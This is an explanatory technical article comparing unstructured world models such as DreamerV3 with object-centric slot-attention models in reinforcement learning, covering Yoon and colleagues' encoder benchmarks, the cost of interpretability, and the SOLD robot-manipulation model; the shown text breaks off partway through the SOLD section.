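# Object-centric and unstructured world models in reinforcement learning: what structure costs and where it pays

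## Two kinds of latent state and how their cost is measured

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change after each action and what reward will follow. A reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error, can practise inside the model to reduce the number of attempts it makes in the real game or on the real robot. The agent first has to encode each camera image as a latent state, which is a vector or set of vectors. Most world models use an unstructured latent (also called holistic or monolithic), which has no built-in division into objects. A smaller number use object-centric latents, which consist of several vectors, each meant to describe one object.

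An object-centric latent is easier for a person to read, at least in principle, because one vector should hold the ball and another the paddle, and a person can inspect each separately. Whether that readability has drawbacks depends on the task and on what one counts as a drawback.

### Learning from pixels

Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, describes reinforcement learning as a loop. At each time step $t$, the agent observes the environment, picks an action $a_t$ from its policy (a rule that gives each action a probability) and receives a reward $r_t$, while the environment moves to its next state. Training searches for the policy that maximizes the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

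This is harder with pixels, because a 64 by 64 colour image holds 12,288 numbers and nothing marks which of them belong to the ball. A single frame also doesn't show how fast the ball is moving or what is behind a wall, so the agent needs some memory.

A model-free agent learns a policy directly from experience, without a world model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common algorithm for this. A model-based agent also learns a world model, which it can use either to search through possible futures each time it has to act or to train its policy beforehand on sequences that the model generates. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the second method "background planning", while most papers on world models call it imagination. Researchers hope that learning a world model will improve sample efficiency, which is the performance reached for a given number of steps in the real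 environment.

### DreamerV3, an unstructured world model

DreamerV3 is the usual baseline when researchers test an object-centric world model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) ran it on more than 150 tasks with one fixed configuration in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still treats it as representative of its kind. DreamerV3 has three parts: a world model, a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from a state, and an actor that chooses actions.

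The world model does the following at each time step:

1. A recurrent network updates a memory vector from the previous memory, latent and action: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$.
2. An encoder looks at the new image $x_t$ together with the memory and draws a latent $z_t$ from a distribution $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$.
3. A dynamics predictor guesses the same latent from memory alone, without the image: $\hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$.
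4. From $h_t$ and $z_t$ together, a decoder redraws the image, while two small networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

The latent $z_t$ is a list of categorical variables, each of which takes one value from a fixed set of codes. The predecessor, DreamerV2, had 32 variables with 32 codes each, so its latent can be written as 1,024 zeros and ones with exactly 32 ones. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) compared these with continuous Gaussian latents on 55 Atari games. The categorical version scored higher on 42 games and lower on 8. They did not know why, but guessed that categorical variables suit abrupt changes, such as entering a new room. The latent is "unstructured" in the sense that no variable is reserved for a particular object, such as the ball. Information about one object may be spread over many variables,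 and one variable may mix information about several objects.

Three losses train the world model together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}\big)\Big]$$

The prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ penalizes errors in the redrawn image, the reward and the continuation flag. The other two losses use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the encoder's output distribution is from the dynamics predictor's guess. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ adjusts only the guess, so the predictor learns to anticipate the encoder, while $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ adjusts only the encoder, which makes the latents easier to predict. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ were too strong, the latent would become perfectly predictable because it contained no information. DreamerV3 therefore gives the encoder's term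 a small weight and switches both terms off once they fall below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits).

The agent's performance depends on training the latent to redraw the image. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the image loss from shaping DreamerV2's latent, the median Atari score fell from 1.64 to 0.04, on a scale where a professional gamer gets 1. Stopping the reward loss from shaping the latent left the median at 1.68. DreamerV3 also depended on the image loss across a set of 14 tasks. However, the image loss weights each part of the image by how many pixels it fills, regardless of its importance. DreamerV2 did poorly at Video Pinball, and the team suspected that the image loss did too little to make the model encode the ball, which fills a single pixel. Slot models that learn by redrawing images have the same weakness.

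The policy learns in imagination. Starting from the latent of some remembered moment, the actor picks an action, the recurrent network updates $h$, the dynamics predictor supplies the next $\hat z$, and the reward network supplies a reward. The model repeats this for 15 steps without drawing any images. Since rewards may come later than that, the critic's estimate $v$ stands in for everything beyond the horizon, through a target that the model computes backwards from the last step:

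$$G_t = r_t + 0.997\,c_t\,\big(0.05\,v_t + 0.95\,G_{t+1}\big)$$

Here $G_t$ is the target at step $t$, $c_t$ is the continuation flag and 0.997 is the discount factor. The weights 0.05 and 0.95 set how much the target relies on imagined rewards rather than the critic's estimates. At the last imagined step, the target is the critic's estimate. The critic learns to predict $G_t$. The actor learns to make an action more likely when its return exceeds the critic's estimate, and a small bonus for randomness keeps it exploring. Imagined states take little compute to generate, and DreamerV2 learned each game from 468 billion of them and only 50 million real inputs.

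### Slot attention, step by step

The object-centric agents need some way to cut an image into objects without anyone telling them where the objects are. Most of them rely on slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. A slot is one vector in an object-centric latent. Slot attention fills $K$ slots from $N$ feature vectors, one for each location in the image, which come from an ordinary convolutional network. The slots start as random draws from a shared distribution. Then each round computes a match score between every location $i$ and every slot $j$, and turns the scores into attention:

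$$M_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\,k(\text{input}_i)\cdot q(\text{slot}_j), \qquad \text{attn}_{i,j} = \frac{e^{M_{i,j}}}{\sum_{l} e^{M_{i,l}}}$$

The functions $k$ and $q$ are learned linear maps into a common space of dimension $D$. The sum in the denominator runs over slots, so the attention weights at each location sum to one across slots, and a larger weight for one slot leaves less for the others. If the sum ran over locations, as in ordinary attention, all the slots could attend to the same object and ignore the rest of the image.

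Each slot then takes a weighted mean of the locations it won:

$$\text{update}_j = \sum_i W_{i,j}\, v(\text{input}_i), \qquad W_{i,j} = \frac{\text{attn}_{i,j}}{\sum_{l} \text{attn}_{l,j}}$$

where $v$ is a third learned map. A small recurrent network, the same one for every slot, merges the update into the slot's old value. Locatello and colleagues ran three such rounds in training.

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. An image has three locations, with a red ball covering locations 1 and 2 and a blue box covering location 3. The value $v$ at each location is a single number for redness: 10, 8 and 0, respectively. By chance, slot A starts out slightly closer to red things and slot B to blue ones.

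| Location | Redness | Scores (A, B) | Attention (A, B) | Weight in A's mean | Weight in B's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ball | 10 | 2, 0 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 2, ball | 8 | 1, 0 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 3, box | 0 | 0, 2 | 0.12, 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.69 |

Each slot's update is its weighted mean of the three redness values, about 8.5 for slot A and 2.6 for slot B. A clean split would give 9 and 0, so slot B still holds some of the ball. But slot A now matches red locations better. Suppose its lead at locations 1 and 2 grows to 4 and 3, and slot B's lead at location 3 grows to 4. The second round gives 8.9 and 0.5, so the slots have nearly separated.

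The model learns good maps by redrawing the image from its slots. A decoder turns each slot separately into a full-size picture and a mask with one value per pixel. A softmax across slots makes the mask values at each pixel sum to one, and the final pixel is the sum of the slots' colours weighted by their masks. If a pixel is red in slot A's picture with mask value 0.9 and blue in slot B's with 0.1, the final pixel is nine parts red to one part blue. The model is trained only on the squared error between the redrawn image and the real one, without object labels. On CLEVR6, a set of rendered scenes with up to six simple objects, the masks scored 98.8 for agreement with the true outlines, where 0 is chance and 100 is a perfect match.

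A slot's entries are unlabeled, so a person must decode the slot to see what it holds. A particle, by contrast, is an object vector with explicit entries for position, scale, depth, transparency and appearance, so one can read the object's position from it directly. Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025), in *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, built a world model called DLPWM on particles.

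### Why slots need an aggregator

Because slots start at random, the ball may land in slot 1 one time and slot 5 the next. Locatello and colleagues prove that shuffling the starting slots shuffles the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. They wanted this property because it forces all slots to share one format and lets any slot hold any object. They also tested a plain network that writes objects into fixed, ordered positions. It scored 60.4 on CLEVR6, compared with 98.8 for slot attention.

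The slots' lack of order makes them harder for other networks to use. DreamerV3 can feed its latent directly into a small network that outputs an action, because each entry always plays the same role. Concatenating seven slots could put the same scene in 5,040 different orders, and the network would have to learn that they are all equivalent. Most rewards also depend on more than one object. A reward for touching a cube depends on both the gripper and the cube, so neither slot alone is enough to determine it.

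An aggregator, usually a transformer or a graph network, deals with both problems by letting the slots exchange information and then combining them into one output, such as an action or a value. Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023) used a transformer in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*. When they fed the same kind of transformer a grid of image regions, they had to tag each region with its location, but slots needed no tag. DLPWM has separate aggregators for the reward predictor, the actor and the critic. *SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2024), a slot world model for robot manipulation, also puts a transformer between the slots and every prediction.

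A world model must also track which slot holds which object over time, since it cannot predict where a ball will go if the ball keeps changing slots. Video versions of slot attention handle this by initializing each frame's slots from the previous frame's slots.

### The case for objects and the case against

The strongest reason to expect a gain from object structure is that the model can reuse what it learns about one object for the others. A ball bounces off a wall the same way wherever the other balls are. If one network predicts the motion of every slot, each ball in each frame is a training example for the same rule. An unstructured model may have to learn about combinations of positions, and three balls with ten possible positions each make a thousand scenes but only ten single-ball situations. The advantage shrinks when objects push each other, because the model then has to learn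 those interactions as well.

Object-centric latents should also make it easier to compare objects. In an odd-one-out task, the agent has to find the object that differs from all the others, and the target changes between episodes. An aggregator can compare slot vectors pair by pair, but if the latent is unstructured, some network must first disentangle the objects. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, lists better recombination of familiar parts, clearer causal pathways and more structured search among the promised benefits of object-centric latents.

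Slots also make the latent state more legible, because a person can draw each slot's mask on the image and check whether it covers a real object. Locatello and colleagues present the attention masks as a step towards more transparent predictions, but concede that how well they explain a network's output needs more work. An agent's decision comes from the aggregator, which mixes information from all the slots again, so a person may know exactly what the agent has separated without knowing why it chose a particular action.

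One argument against slots is that they are a bottleneck, so the policy loses any information they don't capture. The designer usually fixes the number of slots in advance, and if a scene has five objects but the model has four slots, objects have to share a slot or be left out. The model can also divide the image incorrectly. In one of five training runs on a dataset of simple block shapes, slot attention cut the image into stripes, and Locatello and colleagues left that run out of the average. They also expected trouble with complicated backgrounds and textures, which most games and nearly all real rooms have.

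The slot encoder also adds another component that can fail after training has gone well. In DLPWM, an object's particle shifted when the robot arm merely came near it, and Ferraro and colleagues suspect that this disturbed the policy. An unstructured latent can drift too, but it can't lose track of object boundaries because it doesn't divide the scene into objects.

Kim judges a latent state, structured or not, by whether it keeps what its purpose requires and discards what interferes, so a state that suits prediction may not suit control. Which format is better therefore depends partly on the task. The slot format discards little that matters when a task depends on relations among a few clearly separate things, but it is much less useful when the task depends on texture, terrain or the posture of one body. It is still unclear whether a large enough unstructured network learns the useful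 divisions on its own.

### Five kinds of cost

Papers report the final score first. This is a success rate, a total reward or, for Atari, a normalized score, (agent − random play) / (human − random play). The method of averaging over tasks can reverse a ranking. In the DreamerV2 experiments, the model-free agent Rainbow beat IQN, another model-free agent, on the median gamer-normalized score, 1.47 to 1.29. IQN beat Rainbow, 0.21 to 0.17, when scores were normalized by human world records and capped at the record for each game.

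Sample efficiency concerns how many environment steps an agent needs to reach a given score. A step can mean a frame or a decision, so the unit matters. The Atari100k benchmark allows 400,000 frames, about two hours of play, but the agent repeats each action for four frames and so makes only 100,000 decisions. One agent can be less sample-efficient than another and still have a higher final score, depending on when the experiment stops.

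Generalization measures how the score changes when the scene changes after training, for instance through more objects or new combinations of shape and colour. Supporters of object-centric models expect their largest gains here. After training on scenes with at most six objects, slot attention still segmented scenes with up to ten objects well, although segmenting a new scene is easier than acting in it.

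Compute is separate from sample count, and one can often be traded for the other. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, preprint) lists 200 million steps and 7.7 GPU days for Atari, but 50 million steps and 16.1 GPU days for the ProcGen games. The ProcGen agent used about twice the compute on a quarter of the steps because it trained on each observed frame about eight times as much. PPO runs roughly ten times faster than DreamerV3 at a common setting, since it reuses far less of its experience. Larger versions of DreamerV3, up to 400 million parameters, scored higher and needed fewer environment steps. For slot attention, the compute per image grows with the product of the numbers of locations, slots and rounds, and the aggregator adds more.

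Labels and pretraining data are the easiest requirements to overlook. Some object-centric methods need a person to mark objects. Others need no labels but must first be trained on a large collection of images, often gathered by an agent acting at random. Some of these then freeze the encoder while the agent learns. Because the pretraining images also come from the environment, Mosbach and colleagues shift their learning curves to the right by the number of pretraining samples. In a hypothetical case, a slot agent succeeds after 1 million steps and an unstructured agent after 1.5 million. If the slot agent's encoder was pretrained on 1 million frames, the slot agent needed 2 million samples in total, more than the unstructured agent.

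### The interpretability tax

The interpretability tax is the performance, data, labels or compute given up to obtain a model that people can read more easily. The term originally had a narrower meaning. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses it for the performance lost in models designed to be interpretable, by analogy with the "alignment tax" in AI safety. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) had earlier defined a price in terms of predictive accuracy alone, which leaves out data, labels and compute. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared decision trees and found that a method for sparser, more readable ones needed up to a hundred times the computing time.

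For two agents on the same task, the tax in score after $n$ steps is $S_{\text{unstructured}}(n) - S_{\text{object}}(n)$, and the tax in data is the ratio of the steps each needs to reach the same score. The object-based agent can do better on either measure. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) explains why by treating interpretability as a restriction of the learner to a subset of all possible models. The best model in the subset cannot beat the best model overall, but with limited data a learner often chooses better from a smaller set, provided the set still contains a good solution. On this view, the tax on objects is low where the world consists of separable objects and high where it does not. Barbiero (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, goes further and calls the trade-off an artefact of model design.

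The measured performance lost by adding structure also depends on what the comparison holds fixed. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied language models in which most connection weights are zero. Sparser models were easier to interpret but less capable. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both interpretability and capability. A structured model that scores lower than an unstructured one of the same size may therefore catch up if it is made larger, though it would then need more compute.

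A slot agent's lower score shows an interpretability tax only if the object structure causes the gap, rather than a smaller network, a frozen encoder or less tuning. The slots must also be readable. If they hold stripes of the image instead of objects, the agent scores lower without being easier to interpret.

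## Frozen slot encoders with a model-free agent

Before 2023, researchers mostly judged object encoders by how well they segmented or reconstructed images. A few had used one in reinforcement learning, but only for particular problems. Yoon and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison of object encoders with other encoders for control. Their agents use PPO and have no world model, so a low score can't come from poor predictions of the future. Later papers on object-centric world models reuse several of their tasks.

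### Eleven encoders and five tasks

Each agent consists of an encoder, an aggregator and PPO. Yoon and colleagues trained every agent for 2 million environment steps and averaged the results over three random seeds. Three of the eleven encoders learned end to end, which means that the reward shaped them along with the policy. The other eight learned from images beforehand and then served as frozen encoders. They came in three types:

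- Single-vector encoders compress the whole image into one vector. The ordinary convolutional network (CNN) learned end to end. The variational autoencoder (VAE) learned beforehand, by compressing images and redrawing them. MAE-CLS is the summary vector of a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. SLATE-CNN keeps the convolutional layers of the slot encoder SLATE but passes on a single vector instead of slots.
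- Region encoders output one vector for each cell of a fixed grid. CNNFeat takes these vectors from a CNN trained end to end, and MAE-Patch takes them from the masked autoencoder.
- Object encoders output one vector per object, or try to. MultiCNNs trains several CNNs end to end, each producing one vector. Slot-Attention, a larger version of it, IODINE and SLATE all learned beforehand, without labels.

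The original slot attention method decodes each slot into a separate picture and blends the pictures to reconstruct the image. SLATE also uses slot attention, but it converts the image into a grid of discrete codes, which a transformer predicts from the slots. IODINE is an older method that refines its object vectors over many rounds, without the competition for image locations that slot attention uses.

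Single vectors went into a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers, while regions and object vectors went into a transformer. A twelfth agent received the true state instead of images, which consisted of each object's colour, shape, size and two coordinates.

For the 2D tasks, the encoders learned from 1 million scenes in which a program had placed five objects at random. This adds 50% to the number of images from the 2 million steps of one task, although the same encoder served all four 2D tasks. The method also requires generating varied scenes at will, which is easy in a simulator but hard in a real setting such as a kitchen.

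In the 2D tasks the agent is a red circle in a 64 by 64 image, and it moves up, down, left or right. It gets a reward only when it succeeds.

- In Object Goal, it has to reach a blue square without touching any of three other objects.
- In Object Interaction, it has to push a blue square into the bottom left corner while two other squares stand in the way. It can't push two squares at once, and some starting layouts have no solution.
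- In Object Comparison, it has to reach the one object out of four that has no duplicate. The target may be a green square in one episode and a blue triangle in the next.
- In Property Comparison, the target is the only object with a certain colour or a certain shape, such as the only triangle.

In the last two tasks, touching a wrong object ends the episode, as it does in Object Goal. Both tasks are relational, because an object's appearance alone does not make it the target. The fifth task, Object Reaching, is a 3D version of Object Goal with a robot finger.

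### Scores on the 2D tasks

The table gives the share of episodes in which each agent succeeded after 2 million steps.

| Encoder | Type | Object Goal | Object Interaction | Object Comparison | Property Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | given | 0.974 | 0.795 | 0.973 | 0.968 |
| CNN | single vector, end to end | 0.987 | 0.784 | 0.225 | 0.232 |
| VAE | single vector, pretrained | 0.674 | 0.340 | 0.386 | 0.387 |
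| MAE-CLS | single vector, pretrained | 0.448 | 0.129 | 0.209 | 0.206 |
| SLATE-CNN | single vector, pretrained | 0.905 | 0.409 | 0.249 | 0.230 |
| CNNFeat | regions, end to end | 0.976 | 0.291 | 0.192 | 0.189 |
| MAE-Patch | regions, pretrained | 0.901 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.219 |
| MultiCNNs | objects, end to end | 0.974 | 0.490 | 0.537 | 0.567 |
| SLATE | objects, pretrained | 0.985 | 0.787 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
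| Slot-Attention | objects, pretrained | 0.983 | 0.000 | 0.975 | 0.947 |
| Slot-Attention, large | objects, pretrained | 0.986 | 0.047 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| IODINE | objects, pretrained | 0.916 | 0.003 | 0.698 | 0.624 |

Most of the encoders perform similarly on Object Goal. Every agent scores above 0.8 except those with the VAE and MAE-CLS, and the plain CNN does as well as the best slot encoders. The target always looks the same, so a network can learn to detect blue squares without representing anything else as an object.

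The VAE's poor performance comes from the number of objects. With one object in the scene, it scored 0.999 on Object Goal and 0.971 on Object Interaction, about the same as SLATE. The CNN also does worse with more objects. It roughly tied SLATE on Object Goal with four objects (0.985 to 0.979), but when Yoon and colleagues trained agents with six, the CNN fell to 0.746 and SLATE only to 0.95.

On Object Interaction, only SLATE and the CNN come close to the true-state agent, which scores 0.795, probably near the ceiling because some layouts are unsolvable. The other pretrained object encoders score close to zero. Other agents also score low on this task. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2025) reports 0.333 for STICA, a slot world model trained from scratch, and 0.156 for DreamerV3.

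The CNN's good results do not extend to the comparison tasks. It and both region encoders do no better there than an agent that walked into one of the four objects at random, which would succeed about a quarter of the time. SLATE and both versions of Slot-Attention match the score obtained with the true state or come within a few points of it. MultiCNNs succeeds in a little over half of the episodes. It may be using colour alone, since replacing the shapes with new ones left its score unchanged and replacing the colours halved it. Yoon and colleagues suspect that rare rewards gave MultiCNNs too weak a signal to discover objects, which a pretrained encoder doesn't have to do.

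If we define the interpretability tax as the best score without object vectors minus SLATE's score, the tax is 0.002 on Object Goal, −0.003 on Object Interaction and −0.59 on each comparison task. With only three seeds, the first two are ties. If we used Slot-Attention instead of SLATE, the tax on Object Interaction would be 0.784. Both encoders divide the image into slots with the same attention mechanism, so the division into objects can't alone explain a gap that large.

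The advantage on relational tasks also has a limit. In a harder version of Property Comparison, where objects could also differ in size, no agent solved the task within 2 million steps, including the one given the true state. The agent with pretrained slots did about as well as that one, so the difficulty lay in learning the rule rather than in seeing the objects.

### Steps and hours

SLATE and the CNN tied on Object Interaction, but the CNN needed fewer environment steps to get there, even though SLATE started with a pretrained encoder. On the comparison tasks, agents with pretrained slots learned faster than any agent trained end to end, and they generally needed fewer steps than agents with other pretrained encoders.

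Slots look worse when Yoon and colleagues plot success against hours instead of steps, because the agent runs the slot encoder on every image. The CNN's lead over SLATE on Object Interaction becomes much larger. Slots are about level with the end-to-end encoders on Object Goal and remain ahead on the comparison tasks. IODINE was so slow that its curves are on a separate chart. On tasks the CNN can solve, SLATE reaches a similar final score but uses more computing time and 1 million extra images.

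### How much credit the slots deserve

The slot agents differ from the CNN agent in having both slots and a transformer to combine them. To separate their effects, Yoon and colleagues kept the SLATE encoder and replaced the transformer with an MLP.

| SLATE with | Object Goal | Object Interaction | Object Comparison | Property Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.985 | 0.787 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
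| MLP | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.238 | 0.229 |

With the MLP, SLATE loses its whole advantage on the comparison tasks, and the agent does no better than guessing. The transformer alone isn't enough either, since agents with either region encoder also had one and did no better than guessing. Because the agent succeeds only with both slots and a transformer, it makes little sense to credit either with a particular share of the 0.98.

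The region result is weaker evidence than it looks because the grid was coarse. It had only 16 cells, each 16 pixels wide, while an object was about 10 pixels wide. An object could therefore straddle up to four cells, and a cell could contain parts of two objects. A finer grid might have given the transformer better inputs to compare.

The MLP is also an unfair test of slots because they come in no fixed order. Replacing the transformer with an MLP removes both order invariance and the ability to compare objects. Two other aggregators help to separate the effects of these two losses. Deep Sets runs every object vector through the same small network and sums the results, so order doesn't matter, but the objects never interact before the sum. A relational network processes the objects in pairs.

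| Aggregator | True state, Interaction | SLATE, Interaction | Large Slot-Attention, Interaction | True state, Property | SLATE, Property | Large Slot-Attention, Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.027 | 0.787 | 0.047 | 0.968 | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| Deep Sets | 0.697 | 0.103 | 0.273 | 0.880 | 0.513 | 0.650 |
| Relational network | 0.317 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.870 | 0.150 | 0.410 |
| MLP | 0.795 | 0.03 | not run | not run | 0.229 | not run |

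On Property Comparison, SLATE scores 0.229 with the MLP, 0.513 with Deep Sets and 0.980 with the transformer, but only 0.150 with the relational network. Because the relational network compares pairs, its low score counts against attributing a little over a third of the gap between the MLP and the transformer to slot order and the rest to missing comparisons. Some of the differences may come from tuning, since Yoon and colleagues chose the transformer's depth for each task and encoder but took the settings for the two extra aggregators from earlier papers.

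On Object Interaction, an agent given the true state scores anywhere from 0.027 with a transformer to 0.795 with an MLP, which is the most surprising result in the table. If the team had used a transformer everywhere, the true state would have looked useless for pushing a square. The large Slot-Attention encoder improves from 0.047 to 0.273 when Deep Sets replaces the transformer, so the aggregator also explains part of its failure on this task. Yoon and colleagues suggest that SLATE works well with a transformer in the agent because its slots were already fed to a transformer during pretraining. The scores are consistent with that, but SLATE also differs from Slot-Attention in other ways.

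Later experiments support the same conclusion. *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels* (2024), which also feeds pretrained object vectors to a transformer, treats learning the representation and learning to decide as dependent problems. Even the aggregator's last step involves a choice, because the transformer returns one vector per object and these must be reduced to one. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Yoon and colleagues used only the first of these vectors, but that averaging all of them worked best in its own early trials.

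Ugadiarov, Vorobyov and Panov (2023), in *Relational Object-Centric Actor-Critic*, tested frozen SLATE slots with a different learning algorithm. When they averaged the slots and passed the result to an MLP, the slots clearly beat a CNN only in their simplest grid game. Graph networks, which let the slots exchange information, did better with the same slots. They also gave DreamerV3 the concatenated slots in place of the image, and it did worse than ordinary DreamerV3 on every task. The graph networks' success suggests that this was because DreamerV3 had no suitable way to process the slots, rather than because object structure itself hurts performance.

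### New numbers, colours and shapes

Yoon and colleagues next tested the trained agents on changed scenes. With six objects instead of four, SLATE still scored 0.923 on Object Comparison and 0.913 on Property Comparison. Six objects can form patterns that never occur with four, so the agent must have learned something close to a general rule for finding the odd one out.

Slots gave no such advantage on the other two tasks. With five distractors in Object Goal instead of three, the CNN scored 0.910 and SLATE 0.907. With three distractors in Object Interaction instead of two, the CNN scored 0.693 and SLATE 0.700. New distractor colours made little difference to either agent. The CNN generalized about as well as SLATE on the tasks it had learned.

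New colours reduced performance far more on the comparison tasks. The agents had trained on blue and green objects and were tested first with pink in place of green, then with cyan in place of blue as well.

| Encoder | Object Comparison: trained colours | One new | Two new | Property Comparison: trained colours | One new | Two new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 0.933 | 0.480 | 0.183 | 0.943 | 0.663 | 0.293 |
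| SLATE | 0.950 | 0.637 | 0.647 | 0.927 | 0.593 | 0.590 |
| Slot-Attention | 0.937 | 0.600 | 0.377 | 0.920 | 0.513 | 0.357 |
| Slot-Attention, large | 0.930 | 0.923 | 0.650 | 0.957 | 0.453 | 0.443 |

The true-state agent's score falls to chance, while SLATE keeps about two thirds of its score. This is probably because the true state encodes each colour as an integer, its position in a list, and the policy never learned what to do with the integers for pink and cyan. The integers also don't show which colours look alike. SLATE computes its slots from pixels, so the slot for a pink square may still resemble the slots for other squares.

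This makes the true state a poor upper bound for the colour test, since the slots beat only one particular encoding of perfect information. A true state that gave colours as red, green and blue values might have done better. The 3D task used that format, but the team ran no colour test there. New shapes, which the true state also identifies by number, had a similar effect. With two new shapes in Object Comparison, the true-state agent scored 0.213, SLATE 0.447 and the larger Slot-Attention 0.573.

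SLATE's own drop could come from the encoder, which had never seen pink or cyan, or from the aggregator and policy. Two more experiments point mostly to the aggregator and policy. Yoon and colleagues tested the agent on Property Comparison with red and yellow, which were in SLATE's pretraining images but not in the agent's own training. It scored 0.567, no better than the 0.590 it scored with colours new to both SLATE and the agent. They also trained an agent from the start on colours and shapes missing from SLATE's pretraining images, and it reached 0.963 on Object Comparison and 0.9 on Property Comparison. The frozen encoder could evidently separate unfamiliar objects well enough, provided the rest of the agent was trained on the resulting slots.

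A frozen encoder does not always work so well. Ugadiarov and colleagues pretrained SLATE on a grid game with fixed combinations of colour and shape, such as red circles and blue triangles, and then trained an agent on versions with other shapes or colours. With SLATE frozen, the agent learned the new shapes slowly and failed to learn the new colours within 400,000 steps. It learned both when SLATE kept training alongside the policy. A plausible reason for the difference from Yoon and colleagues' results is that they pretrained on a million scenes that mixed colours and shapes freely.

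### A robot finger and imperfect slots

The 2D scenes are all uncluttered and chosen so that slot encoders can segment them. *Is an OCR beneficial for learning robotic manipulation?* (2025) describes reinforcement learning tests of object encoders as typically limited to simple 2D environments or toy tasks. Object Reaching is somewhat more complex. The agent moves one finger of a simulated three-fingered robot and has to touch a blue cube before it touches a red, yellow or green one. It sets three joint positions and has to infer the finger's position from the image alone.

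SLATE learned from 1 million images gathered by a random policy. It sometimes split objects between slots and failed to capture the finger accurately. The SLATE agent still learned faster and reached a higher final success rate than the agents with a CNN, a VAE or the true state, the only three that Yoon and colleagues compared it with here. The true state already contains all the information about the cubes that an encoder could extract, so SLATE's lead over it most likely reflects how easily PPO could learn from each format, as with the true state and the transformer on Object Interaction.

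Segmentation quality was a poor guide to control in 2D as well. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the true outlines, Slot-Attention scored between 0.928 and 0.936 on images from the four tasks, and SLATE scored between 0.910 and 0.919. Yet SLATE was the better encoder for control overall. On Object Interaction, where the agent pushes squares, its success rate was 0.787 and Slot-Attention's was zero. Across the four pretrained object encoders, better segmentation was associated with lower success on every task. Four encoders are too few to establish a trade-off, and Yoon and colleagues think that segmentation stops mattering once it is good enough.

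In 3D tasks, a frozen slot encoder may be good enough for a model-free agent only under narrow conditions. Ugadiarov and colleagues reran the PPO agent with SLATE on Object Reaching. With the original colours and the released encoder, it learned quickly, although their own slot-based agent overtook it after 200,000 steps. The same PPO agent did poorly with a violet target and orange, yellow and cyan distractors, for which they pretrained a new SLATE. They attribute this to the agent's sensitivity to encoder quality and suggest pretraining SLATE for longer. The task can also be learned without slots. In Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026), *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, the unstructured planning agent EfficientZero V2 learned it about as fast as ObjectZero, a slot-based planner built on EfficientZero V2.

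## SOLD, a slot world model, on robot manipulation

SOLD has a world model that predicts slots. It trains its policy inside that model, as DreamerV3 does, and keeps adjusting its encoder as the agent learns. The agents that Yoon and colleagues tested had no world model, and most of them kept their encoders frozen. Mosbach and colleagues, who published the final version of SOLD at ICML in 2025, believe it is the first agent to learn purely from the imagined sequences of an object-centric model trained on pixels. SOLD's tasks resemble those of Yoon and colleagues, but a simulated robot arm performs them.

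### From frames to slots

SOLD first trains its encoder alone. The encoder is SAVi, a version of slot attention for video. SAVi runs three rounds of attention on the first frame and one on each later frame, which starts with the slots from the frame before. The slots for the first frame start from learned vectors instead of random draws, which the team found more stable. SAVi learns by reconstructing about a million frames from episodes in which the robot moves at random. The designer sets the number of slots for each environment, from 2 to 10, and spare slots stay empty.

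The agent then starts to act, and all parts of the world model train together on its stored experience. A transformer receives the slots of every frame so far, along with the actions, and predicts the slots of the next frame. Its layers separate two kinds of attention:

- In temporal attention, each slot reads only its own past. The slot for a cube can compare the cube's last few positions and work out how fast it is moving.
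- In relational attention, each slot reads all the slots from the same time step. The cube's slot can read the gripper's slot and register that the two are about to touch.

Both use the same weights for every slot. The dynamics loss compares the prediction with the real frame in two ways:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \sum_{t=S}^{S+T-1}\Big[\lVert \hat Z_t - e(o_t)\rVert^2 + \lVert \hat o_t - o_t\rVert^2\Big]$$

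The model sees $S$ real frames and predicts the next $T$. The first term compares the predicted slots $\hat Z_t$ with $e(o_t)$, the slots that the encoder extracts from the real image $o_t$. The second term compares $o_t$ with $\hat o_t$, the image decoded from the predicted slots. The first term matches slots by index, so it only makes sense if SAVi keeps each object in the same slot from frame to frame. The second term is small for any slot values that decode to the right image.

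After the first $S$ frames, the transformer takes its own predictions as input, even in training. An error in one frame therefore carries over to the next, and the transformer has to learn to handle imperfect inputs, as it must in imagination.

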